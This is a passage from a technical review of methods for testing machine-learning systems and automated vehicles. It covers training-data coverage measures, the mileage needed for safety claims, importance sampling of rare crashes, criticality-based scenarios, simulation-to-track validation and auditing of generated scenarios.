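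Coverage can also be used to check a learned system's training data, but one example of each combination may not be enough. In the earlier example of ships and trucks, every pairing of vehicle and background appears at least once, so two-way coverage is 100 percent. A network could still learn to recognise the sea instead of the ship.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that plain coverage leaves out how often each combination occurs, which matters because training strengthens a pattern through repetition. In a pilot study with several standard learning algorithms on one data set, they found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect. The usual measures of feature importance did not predict it.

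### Comparing training data with data from use

A tester who wants to move a model to a new place can ask which combinations occur there but not in its training data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) turned this into a measure. Write Aₜ for the set of t-way settings in the training data and Bₜ for those in the data from use. The *coverage difference* is:

(number of settings in Bₜ but not in Aₜ) / (number of settings in Bₜ)

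A value of 0 means that the training data contain every t-way setting met in use, and 1 means that they contain none.

Their example used satellite images of California, in which a model had to say whether an aircraft was present. A model trained on 21,151 images from the south of the state did worse in the north. A model trained on 10,849 images from the north did no worse in the south, despite having about half as much training data. They described each image by 12 features, divided each feature into three ranges, and compared which combinations of ranges for two features appeared in each region. The southern data lacked 12 percent of the combinations found in the north, while the northern data lacked only 2 percent of those found in the south.

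The coverage differences are consistent with the observed result, but they explain it after the fact. With only two transfers to compare, a useless measure would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly. Kuhn, who presents the example, lists empirical studies as still planned.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. They described every image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dark the image was, and where it fell on a map, produced by a second network, that placed similar images close together. They then split the rotated images into those whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training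 and those with at least one new pair.

| Rotation | Two-way settings new to the network | Training settings absent from the rotated images | Accuracy, all settings seen in training | Accuracy, at least one new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

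Images with new settings were clearly harder, since accuracy was lower on them at every angle. But the share of new settings did not predict the loss of accuracy. It stayed between 5 and 10 percent while overall accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. The share of training settings missing from the rotated images did rise steadily as accuracy fell.

The fourth column poses the biggest problem for using coverage as a safety argument. When images were rotated 90 degrees, the network misclassified 79 percent of those for which every pair of factor settings had appeared in training. Rotation was not among the listed factors, and only the map reflected it, indirectly. When Cody and colleagues left the map out, the relation between coverage and error disappeared. Computing the measure also required knowing which digit each image showed, and a tester with those labels and the network can measure its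 accuracy directly.

The team had more success using coverage to choose training data. They trained one network on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees and another on digits at 15 degrees alone, then tested both on 30,000 images, 10,000 each at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Only 232 of the test images had settings that were new to the first network, compared with 1,337 for the second. The first network's overall accuracy was about 85 percent, compared with 73 percent for the second. Some of the gain may come from its larger training set, which had 12,000 images instead of 9,000, and from the test images at 30 degrees, an angle it had already trained on.

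Later results are mixed. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried the reverse measure on six small data sets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. It nearly always gave different values for the examples a classifier got right and those it got wrong. Part of that difference may come from the sizes of the groups. The wine data leave about 36 examples for each test, and a classifier with 85 percent accuracy gets about five of them wrong. Those five wines are bound to contain fewer combinations than the other 31, whatever caused the errors.

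The Pentagon has paid for software that makes these comparisons routine. Its developers first wrote parts of it for Project Maven, the programme behind the image-recognition system whose accuracy reportedly drops in bad weather. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reports that models performed more erratically on combinations missing from their training data. It calls the relation between performance and a combination's frequency "not clear". The team suspects that performance evens out once a combination appears often enough in the training data, but has not yet worked out how often that is.

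### Weighting combinations by how often they occur

Covering arrays include rare and common combinations alike, so the share of tests a system passes is a poor estimate of its average performance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's true accuracy there is 90.7 percent.

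Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to a formal description of the operating domain. The description, called an ontology, lists the things that can occur, their properties and how they relate. For automatic trains, it includes stretches of track with their length and curvature, signals with their state and position, weather, and road vehicles. Dividing each property into ranges splits the whole domain into classes, and each class gets a probability. For example, if 3/7 of the animals in a domain are dogs and 1/3 of the dogs are black, the class of black dogs has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

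Nobody could fill in a probability for every combination by hand, so the modeller gives the frequency of each property and describes how the properties depend on each other. The frequencies alone are not enough. If it snows on 5 percent of journeys and half of all journeys are in the dark, anywhere from 0 to 5 percent of journeys could have both snow and darkness. An algorithm finds a joint distribution that fits the frequencies and the dependencies. Testers draw combinations at random from this distribution and turn each one into a concrete test, for instance by picking an exact curvature within its range. They can then use standard statistics for random samples to calculate how many tests a given accuracy claim requires.

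The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none, and cites earlier experiments in which even rough models beat combinatorial selection. The cats and dogs example shows that this isn't always true. A tester who has no statistics and uses equal numbers of each measures 90 percent, which is much closer to the true figure than the results of either tester who got the proportions wrong.

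Ideally, the modeller would keep dividing classes until the failure rate was the same throughout each one. Testers could then safely use results from any condition in a class to infer performance at its untested conditions. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, so a class with a good average can still contain conditions where the system fails.

### Labelling driving scenes cheaply

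Measuring the coverage of recorded drives requires noting what happened in each one, which takes a person 10 to 15 minutes per scene. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automated this for 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each, recorded by vehicles of the driverless-car company Nuro. It classified the scenes using a list of 68 types of conflict between road users, such as a car turning across another's path, taken from a large US study of human drivers.

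The team started with labels for 10,000 scenes and used 8,000 of them to train a vision-language model, which then labelled the other 80,000 scenes from video frames. A much smaller model, SCOUT, learned to reproduce those labels. It uses numbers the vehicle's perception software has already computed, so it doesn't have to process the video again.

SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene and the larger model takes 69.4, so processing 90,000 scenes on one graphics card would take about 8 days with SCOUT instead of 72. On a scale that accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, SCOUT scored 0.80 and the larger model 0.84. The reference labels came mostly from an automated annotator, so these scores partly measure how closely each model's output matches that annotator's.

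Errors of this kind matter more for coverage than for most uses. Suppose a type of conflict never occurred in the 90,000 scenes, but SCOUT wrongly labels one scene in a thousand as containing it. The fleet would appear to have 90 examples of a situation it has never encountered. A person would have to check the scenes labeled with any rare type before counting that type as covered. SCOUT also labels each type of conflict separately, so its output doesn't show which combinations of conflict, weather and light the fleet has encountered.

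### Factors nobody listed

All these figures depend on which factors the tester chose to list. The 13 tests of ten conditions have 100 percent three-way coverage. Suppose an eleventh condition, water across the road, also matters, and the road was dry in every test. The number of three-way settings rises to 1,320, and the same 13 tests contain 1,140 of them, so coverage falls to 86 percent. That still sounds reassuring, although no test had water on the road. The 68 conflicts used for SCOUT have a similar gap because they leave out the category in which a single vehicle runs off the road.

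Testers can find out by experiment which factors belong on the list. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe such an experiment in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a talk that shares its title with the study of rotated digits. They left chosen conditions out of the training images for an aircraft detector and measured whether it then did worse on images with those conditions. Landscape type, time of day and image resolution made a clear difference. They detected no effect from the satellite camera's angle, and the results for season were inconsistent. Such experiments can shorten or justify a list, but they only work for factors recorded with the images.

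A program can also propose the factors, as the map of similar images did for the rotated digits. Cody and Freeman had programs learn new features that separate the classes in their six data sets. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the best of three such methods made coverage a better guide to errors. In three others, all on the rice data, even the best method made it a worse guide. The programs learned these features from all the data, including the test examples and their correct answers, which a tester would not have for new conditions. Learned features also rarely have a plain meaning, which makes warnings based on them hard to use, since a commander can act on a warning about snow at night but not on one about region 17 of a map.

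Defenders of coverage can also point out that the gaps it finds are real even when the list of factors is incomplete. If the list includes snow and no test has snow, testers know exactly what to try next. An incomplete list undermines only the claim that nothing is missing. Random samples of actual use do not depend on a list, because unlisted factors appear in them as often as they do in use, although a sample of ordinary size will usually miss the rare ones.

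## Searching simulated traffic for rare crashes

A random sample of a car's actual use is ordinary driving, in which the worst failures are so rare that a fleet would have to drive for years to measure how often they happen. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles this would take. Researchers have since built simulated traffic in which dangerous events are common, and a way to correct the results for how much more often those events occur than in real traffic.

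### How many miles a safety claim needs

In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Write F for this rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet with exactly this rate completes n miles without a death with a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF). If n is large enough to make that probability 5 percent, a fleet that does drive n miles without a death has shown with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than F. Solving for n gives:

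n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet had 55 cars when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of passing the test, and one 20 percent safer has a 9 percent chance.

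Estimating the fleet's death rate takes much longer. At 95 percent confidence, a count of x deaths has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. A 20 percent margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. If the fleet's death rate really is 20 percent lower than the human rate, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving that the fleet is safer.

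The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that people have read too much into these figures. It correctly notes that a car ten times as safe as a human driver could be proven better sooner, and that RAND claimed only that road tests are not enough, not that such cars cannot be tested. The safer car would still have to drive 275 million miles without a death, though it would have a 74 percent chance of doing so. Less serious events require far less driving. At 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Strictly, though, the count starts again with each new version of the software.

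### The heavy tail of rare situations

Test drives also reveal failures for engineers to fix, but finding them this way becomes slow when the failures have a *heavy tail*, meaning that individually rare situations make up much of the total risk. Suppose a car fails in 10 situations that each occur once in a million miles, 1,000 that each occur once in 100 million, and 100,000 that each occur once in 10 billion. Each group causes one failure per 100,000 miles, so the car fails three times per 100,000 miles in total.

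After 10 million miles of driving, engineers have almost certainly seen all 10 of the most common situations, but only about 10 percent of the middle group and 0.1 percent of the rarest. If they fix everything they have seen, the failure rate falls from 3 to 1.9 per 100,000 miles. Another 10 million miles reduces it only to 1.8.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90 percent of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should check basic driving skills as well as extreme cases.

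### Making danger common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* is a statistical method for estimating the frequency of rare events. Testers simulate the dangerous events far more often than they occur in reality, then give each result less weight to make up for it. Write p(x) for the true probability of a course of events x, q(x) for its probability in the simulator, and c(x) for the probability that the car crashes if x happens. The crash rate is then:

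Σ p(x) × c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

The two sides are equal because q(x) cancels. The right-hand side is an average over simulated runs, with each crash weighted by p(x)/q(x).

Suppose each run is one mile long, and another driver swerves into the car's lane in one run in a million. The car crashes in 30 percent of these cases and never otherwise, so its true rate is 0.3 crashes per million miles. An ordinary simulation of 100,000 runs would probably contain no swerves. If the testers make the swerve happen in one run in a hundred, they get about 1,000 swerves and 300 crashes. They then weight each crash by (1/1,000,000) / (1/100), or 1/10,000. The estimate is 300 × (1/10,000) / 100,000, which is 0.3 per million miles, with a margin of error of about 11 percent. An ordinary simulation would need a billion runs, 10,000 times as many, to produce 300 crashes.

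An estimate is *unbiased* if it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test. Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) × c(x) is, which means that every sequence of events that could lead to a crash on the road must have some chance of happening in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians never step out from between parked cars, the estimate omits those crashes and is too low, however many runs the testers add.

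A tiny probability in the simulator meets this condition, but the estimate can still be misleading. For example, a second hazard might also occur in one mile in a million and always cause a crash, but occur in only one simulated run in a billion. Its weight would be 1,000. A test of 100,000 runs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, so nearly every test would give about 0.3 crashes per million miles when the true rate is 1.3. The rare test that included it would give about 10,000 per million. The average over all possible tests would be correct, but a developer usually runs only one, and the margin of error calculated from a test that missed the hazard would not account for it.

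### Training the surrounding traffic

The weight of a run is the product of p/q for every action of every surrounding vehicle. Real traffic has many vehicles acting from moment to moment, so small changes to many actions can make the weights vary enormously. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid this by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, and only at dangerous moments. All other actions keep their natural probabilities, so their p/q is 1.

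The natural probabilities come from a model fitted to large sets of driving data from the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. At a dangerous moment, a separate formula identifies the most threatening vehicle and the manoeuvre that makes it a threat. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, from 0.1 to 99.9 percent.

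Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. Runs with a crash received a penalty that grew with the crash's weight, and all other runs scored zero. Reducing the average penalty makes the weighted results vary less, so testers need fewer runs. But crashes are so rare that almost all the training data contain no useful information, which the team calls the "curse of rarity". They therefore removed the moments when no action by the surrounding vehicles would have affected the risk of a crash, and joined the remaining moments together. In one experiment this removed 99.3 percent of time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

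In an earlier setup, the network generated its own training data, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. If the network rarely chooses a manoeuvre that would cause a crash, the crash seldom appears in its training data, so training does not correct this. Feng and colleagues solved the problem by fixing the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre at 1 percent when collecting the data.

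They then compared accelerated tests with ordinary ones, using simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. Both kinds of test ran until the margin of error was 30 percent of the estimate at 90 percent confidence, which takes about 30 crashes in ordinary simulation. Reaching that precision took 190 million drives in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. In other highway tests, with different numbers of lanes and distances of up to 25 kilometres, the reduction was 940- to 2,300-fold. At a simulated German roundabout, it was about 2,400-fold.

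The team also ran far more drives than they needed, to check for bias. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in the natural traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weighting works, at least for the simple simulated cars in these experiments.

The claim of a 100,000-fold speed-up comes from tests on two tracks in Michigan, where a real Lincoln sedan running a version of the open-source driving system Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. However, the team had simplified the traffic model, because even an accelerated test with the full model would have taken around 10,000 laps. The car also received the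 positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests measured how well it chose its manoeuvres but not whether its cameras and other sensors would have detected the other vehicles.

### When a count of crashes is not a crash rate

Finding failures is easier than estimating how often they happen. Lee and colleagues searched for likely failures in aircraft collision avoidance but did not produce an accident rate. Feng and colleagues also trained eight surrounding vehicles simply to make the car crash as often as possible. In one result, three vehicles worked together to box the car in. An engineer can learn from that crash, but it does not show how often real drivers would do the same. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator built for such tests, similarly criticizes predefined scenarios because their mix does not match real traffic.

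A high count of simulated crashes may not show that the tested car drives badly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from earlier research. The surrounding vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 crashes produced by one test method and in 151 of the 192 produced by another. A third method produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct.

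Whether to count crashes that other drivers cause depends on the purpose of the test. A crash rate meant for comparison with human drivers should include them, since reckless drivers hit careful people too. An engineer looking for faults in the car needs tests in which a competent driver could avoid the crash.

### Selecting scenarios by criticality

Li and colleagues choose such tests by *criticality*, which they define by how few safe actions the car has. For two scenarios with the same road layout, the first is at least as critical as the second if every action that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. The hardest fair test is the most critical scenario in which the car can still proceed safely.

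Suppose a car waits 16 metres from the point where it will merge into a main road. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches that point in 4 seconds, travelling at 8 metres per second. If it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it then needs 8 metres to stop. A vehicle on the main road travelling at the speed limit of 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in those 4 seconds. The hardest fair test therefore has one vehicle approaching at the speed limit from 60 metres away and another standing 8 metres beyond the merge point. If either gap is smaller, the car has to wait.

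When a car merges safely in one test, testers would like to conclude that it will also merge safely whenever the gaps in traffic are larger. The FAA reasons this way when it tests an aircraft at its most critical weight. The inference requires that making a scenario easier never turns success into failure, though performance can still change abruptly. Li and colleagues call a driving system that meets this requirement "rational".

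In tests of eight open driving systems on merging, changing lanes and crossing two kinds of intersection, all eight had safety failures near the boundary between waiting and going in at least one type of scenario. One system failed this way in 71.5 percent of the test cases at intersections with yield signs. Five of the eight also failed some scenarios despite passing harder ones, in 1.7 to 7.3 percent of cases for the affected types of scenario. The five included all four systems that use AI end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions, but only one of the four with separate modules for each stage.

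Irrelevant details also changed some decisions. One end-to-end system merged safely in front of a vehicle that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second vehicle behind that one, 45 metres from the merge point, the system waited for both to pass. Waiting is safe, but the second vehicle did not affect whether there was room to merge ahead of the first. Passing the hardest tests is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would do in easier, untested ones.

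### A full assessment from 2026

The framework of Liu and colleagues tests driving skills and the crash rate separately. The skills test openly relies on interpolation, assuming that a system that passes one case will also pass nearby cases. The harder the case, the smaller the region a pass covers. In their example of a vehicle cutting in, they set the probability of a hidden failure inside such a region to zero. Their stated 95 percent confidence therefore depends on an assumption that the results from Li and colleagues cast doubt on for end-to-end systems. The assumption may be safer for Autoware, which Li and colleagues never found failing a scenario after passing a harder one.

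Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran both tests in simulation on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of that system. The system passed on 6 of 14 skills. It had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, but collided in 79 percent of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 71 percent where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving.

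The second test used importance sampling in simulated city traffic and gave a rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles in Michigan's crash records. The result applies to fair weather, daylight and roads with a 30 mph limit, and Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The tests also exposed a previously unknown fault that made the software stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it.

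A crash rate this high is a poor test of a method for measuring rare events. By the earlier formula, a 20 percent margin of error requires about 96 crashes, which Autoware would have in about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulation. A car as safe as a human driver would take 32 million miles to have that many, so accelerated testing matters much more for such a car. The best evidence that the method works at such low rates is still the 2023 highway experiment, in which Feng and colleagues compared its results with those of 234 million ordinary drives.

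### Errors in the traffic model

The weights correct only for the difference between the accelerated traffic and the model of natural traffic. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased in the sense that it agrees on average with tests in that model. If real drivers swerve three times in a million miles and the model has them swerve once, the car in the earlier example crashes 0.9 times per million miles, but the estimate is 0.3. More runs would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate near 0.3. Feng and colleagues modelled only road layouts and moving vehicles, and left conditions such as weather for later work.

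Liu and colleagues respond to this objection by fitting the model to crash records. Natural driving data contain too few crashes to show how they happen, so each simulated driver has a small probability of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. The team adjusts these probabilities until the simulated mix of crashes resembles the real one. With human drivers only, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records.

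That agreement is encouraging, but it arose partly because the team had tuned the model towards real crash frequencies. The crash records are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the national figure from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles.

Records of human crashes also don't show how people behave around a car that drives unlike a human. Autoware overreacted to vehicles cutting in ahead of it in 81 percent of the skills-test cases, and Liu and colleagues warn that unexpectedly hard or early braking can cause rear-end collisions. How often this happens depends on how attentively people follow such a car, which a model of ordinary traffic may represent incorrectly.

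Some conclusions hold even if the model is badly wrong. It would have to be off by a factor of about 1,000 for Autoware to be as safe as a human driver, whereas a threefold error could reverse a finding that a car is twice as safe. Testers can also correct a known error without new tests, as with the sign reader's day and night scores. If swerves prove three times as common as they assumed, they can triple the weight of each swerve crash. But a crash in simulation may still not happen with the real car.

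Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method, and recommended pilot schemes on public roads, with rules that change as evidence comes in. Such schemes can improve a traffic model long before they can establish a death rate. In 10 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about 0.1 deaths on average, which is too few to estimate the rate. But it would encounter about 30 swerves, compared with the 10 that the faulty model predicts, and its engineers could use the difference to correct the model.

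## When a simulated result counts as evidence

A simulated car may not behave like the real one, even if the simulated traffic behaves exactly like real traffic. Its virtual sensors may give it a clearer view, and its steering may respond differently. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured this difference by repeating simulated tests on a track with a Lincoln sedan. The car ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

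### A pedestrian who hesitates

The track, GoMentum Station in California, has streets and intersections for testing vehicles. The team built a virtual copy of part of it from laser scans and photographs, including the bumps and cracks in the road. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on.

They wrote this scenario as a program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes that vary at random. The program fixes the starting positions and draws three numbers: how long after the car the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long the hesitation lasts (1 to 3 seconds). Every value in a range is equally likely. Each set of three numbers is one test case, so anyone who reads the program knows exactly which conditions the tests could include.

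The team also wrote the safety requirement as a formula:

G (dist > 2.5 m)

G means "at every moment", and dist is the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The score of a run is its smallest distance minus 2.5 metres, so a negative score is a failure and a large positive one is a comfortable pass. The 2.5-metre limit is crude because the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its sides are 0.95 metres from it. A distance of 2.4 metres could be a near miss in front of the car or a gap of more than a metre beside it.

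A second program, VerifAI, drew 1,294 test cases at random, ran them in the simulator and scored them. About 2 percent, or roughly 26, failed. The team then chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but were close to failing cases, and two that had passed and were surrounded by passing cases. They left out some failures at long starting delays, which were hard to reproduce with the track equipment.

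On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half-day to complete about 25 runs. The table shows the 23 runs that Fremont and colleagues report.

| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Smallest distance on the track | Track runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 |
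| Failing 2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 |
| Near failure 1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 |
| Near failure 2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 |
| Near failure 3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 |

### What 23 runs can support

Simulated failures recurred in five of eight track runs (62.5 percent), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Simulated passes recurred in 14 of 15 runs (93.3 percent). With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 24 to 91 percent for failures and about 68 to almost 100 percent for passes. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent trials although the runs repeat only seven conditions.

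The simulator seems to have helped find failures. If its predictions had been no better than chance, the probability that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight would have been less than 1 percent. Counting conditions instead of runs gives weaker evidence. Three of the seven conditions produced an unsafe run, and the two where the simulator predicted failure were both among them, which would happen by chance one time in seven.

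Simulated passes call for more caution because there are so many of them. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 passing cases failed on the track, that would be about 85 cases, more than three times the number the simulator flagged. The true number is probably lower, since the team chose 10 of the 15 track runs from cases that were close to failures. But the other five runs are too few to show this, because even though all five passed, the result is compatible at 95 percent confidence with a success rate as low as 55 percent. One of the five also came within 0.3 metres of the limit, although the simulation had predicted a margin of almost 3 metres.

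A large simulated margin did not guarantee a pass on the track. The only simulated pass that failed there had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven. It had looked risky only because similar cases had failed. One example proves little, but it gives testers a reason to check the results of similar cases as well as a case's own score.

### Why the track runs differed

Fremont and colleagues suspected several causes. Their operators had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and GPS errors could shift the car's starting position. The simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator, which could change its timing.

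To remove the effect of the hand-started dummy, the team worked out the dummy's actual movements from recordings of four track runs, then simulated each run five more times with those values. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which is the largest mismatch between two paths in position or time, with one second counting as much as one metre. The simulated paths differed from the track paths by about 5 to 11 on this scale, and from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator represented a slight uphill slope poorly.

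If the mismatch were small enough, testers could transfer a guarantee from the simulation to the track. Suppose the simulated car stays at least 6 metres from the pedestrian, and the real car is always within 1 metre of the simulated car's position at the same moment. If the pedestrian moves identically in both, the real car stays at least 5 metres away. If the mismatch could reach 5 metres, the real car could come as close as 1 metre. The team concluded that the simulation was good enough to choose track tests but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

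The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the differences between repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. Testers who run a simulated case only once can't tell whether it would pass again.

A track result that matches the simulation may also have a different cause. The first failing case produced two unsafe runs on the track. In one, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other, its planning software kept switching between giving way and going first. An engineer who fixed only the fault behind the simulated failure might leave the other fault in the car.

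### Combining cheap tests with expensive ones

Developers of automated driving usually run intermediate tests between the simulator and the track. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. Eight of them described a series of increasingly realistic tests. Testers start with a model of the system, then run its real software, then add the real hardware, and finally use the whole vehicle. The early tests are cheap and make faults easier to isolate. The later ones expose delays, hardware failures and sensor effects that software simulation leaves out.

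*Multi-fidelity testing* combines results from such levels in one estimate. Write s(x) for simulated success in test case x and f(x) for real success, each equal to 1 or 0. The tester simulates many cases and tries a few of them both ways. The estimated real success rate is then:

(average of s over the many cases) − (average of s − f over the few)

The second term corrects for the simulator's average error. Suppose a car succeeds in 95 percent of 10,000 simulated cases, and the testers repeat 200 of those cases on a track. Three succeed only in simulation and one succeeds only on the track, so the average error is (3 − 1)/200, or 1 percentage point. Subtracting this error gives an estimate of 94 percent, with a margin of about 2 points at 95 percent confidence. The 200 track runs alone would give a margin of about 3.3 points, and the testers would need about 540 track runs to reduce it to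 2 points.

The saving depends on how often the two kinds of test disagree. They disagree in 2 percent of cases in this example, but they disagreed in 4 of 23 runs, or 17 percent, in the experiment by Fremont and colleagues. At that rate, the same formula would give a margin of almost 6 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. A formula that gave the simulator less weight would avoid the loss but gain little. The 17 percent is probably higher than for ordinary cases, because the team selected many cases near the boundary between passing and failing.

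The testers must also draw the repeated cases at random from the operational profile. If they pick the interesting ones, the measured error applies only to those cases. Even with random sampling, the method estimates average performance, not worst-case performance.

The people Song and colleagues interviewed judged a simulator by what they wanted to learn from it. A simulator that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route around obstacles may be useless for testing whether the car detects them, because shadows, reflections and surface materials are hard to reproduce. Newer techniques that rebuild scenes from recorded images have reduced this problem, but the interviewees still found physical materials and reflections difficult to reproduce.

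The software can also differ between the simulator and the car. One interviewee explained that a model may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer. This is a practical reason to follow the Department of Defense's advice to simulate the actual software on its intended processors. Another interviewee described serious failures that occurred only occasionally and that nobody could reproduce under the same conditions. None of the nine interviewees knew a general solution.

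The interviewees also had no established way to tell when their scenarios covered enough or were realistic enough. Teams decided based on requirements, measurements, accumulated mileage and engineering judgement, and sometimes stopped because they ran out of time or equipment. The study shows that experienced testers at several large manufacturers regard the question as open in 2026. It can't show how common these practices are, because seven of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts and the researchers did not inspect the companies' tests.

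### Auditing scenarios that a generator invents

Some simulators now generate their own scenarios using a *world model*, a learned program that predicts how a scene will develop, often as video, and responds to what the tested car does. Companies including Waymo use them. Testers may request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with no pedestrian. The model may also produce a crash that could not happen on a real road.

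Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose keeping separate counts of what testers requested, what the simulator produced, and what counts as valid evidence. Their measure of valid coverage is:

(requested conditions with valid evidence) / (all requested conditions)

Testers might request 20 conditions, of which the simulator produces 16, and only 12 of those have a plausible run. Requested coverage is then 100 percent, realised coverage is 80 percent and valid coverage is 60 percent. A developer who reports only requested coverage leaves out that 8 of the 20 conditions had no plausible run.

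Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from the traffic simulator TeraSim. They classed 230 as genuine failures of the driving system, 299 as genuine dangerous situations, and the other 690, or 57 percent, as artefacts of the simulation. For example, an emergency stop is an artefact if the car brakes because two pieces of the simulated map don't connect.

They then compared ways of choosing 100 events for further study. Choosing for the widest coverage gave 17 genuine failures and 58 artefacts. Choosing the riskiest events gave 100 genuine failures and no artefacts, but they covered a much narrower range of conditions. The team's own method gave 99 genuine failures and no artefacts, with nearly as much coverage as the first method. However, it works partly by penalising events that look like artefacts, and the team scored it with their own artefact labels. The result therefore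 shows that the penalty works when the labels are right, but not that the method would find artefacts nobody had recognised.

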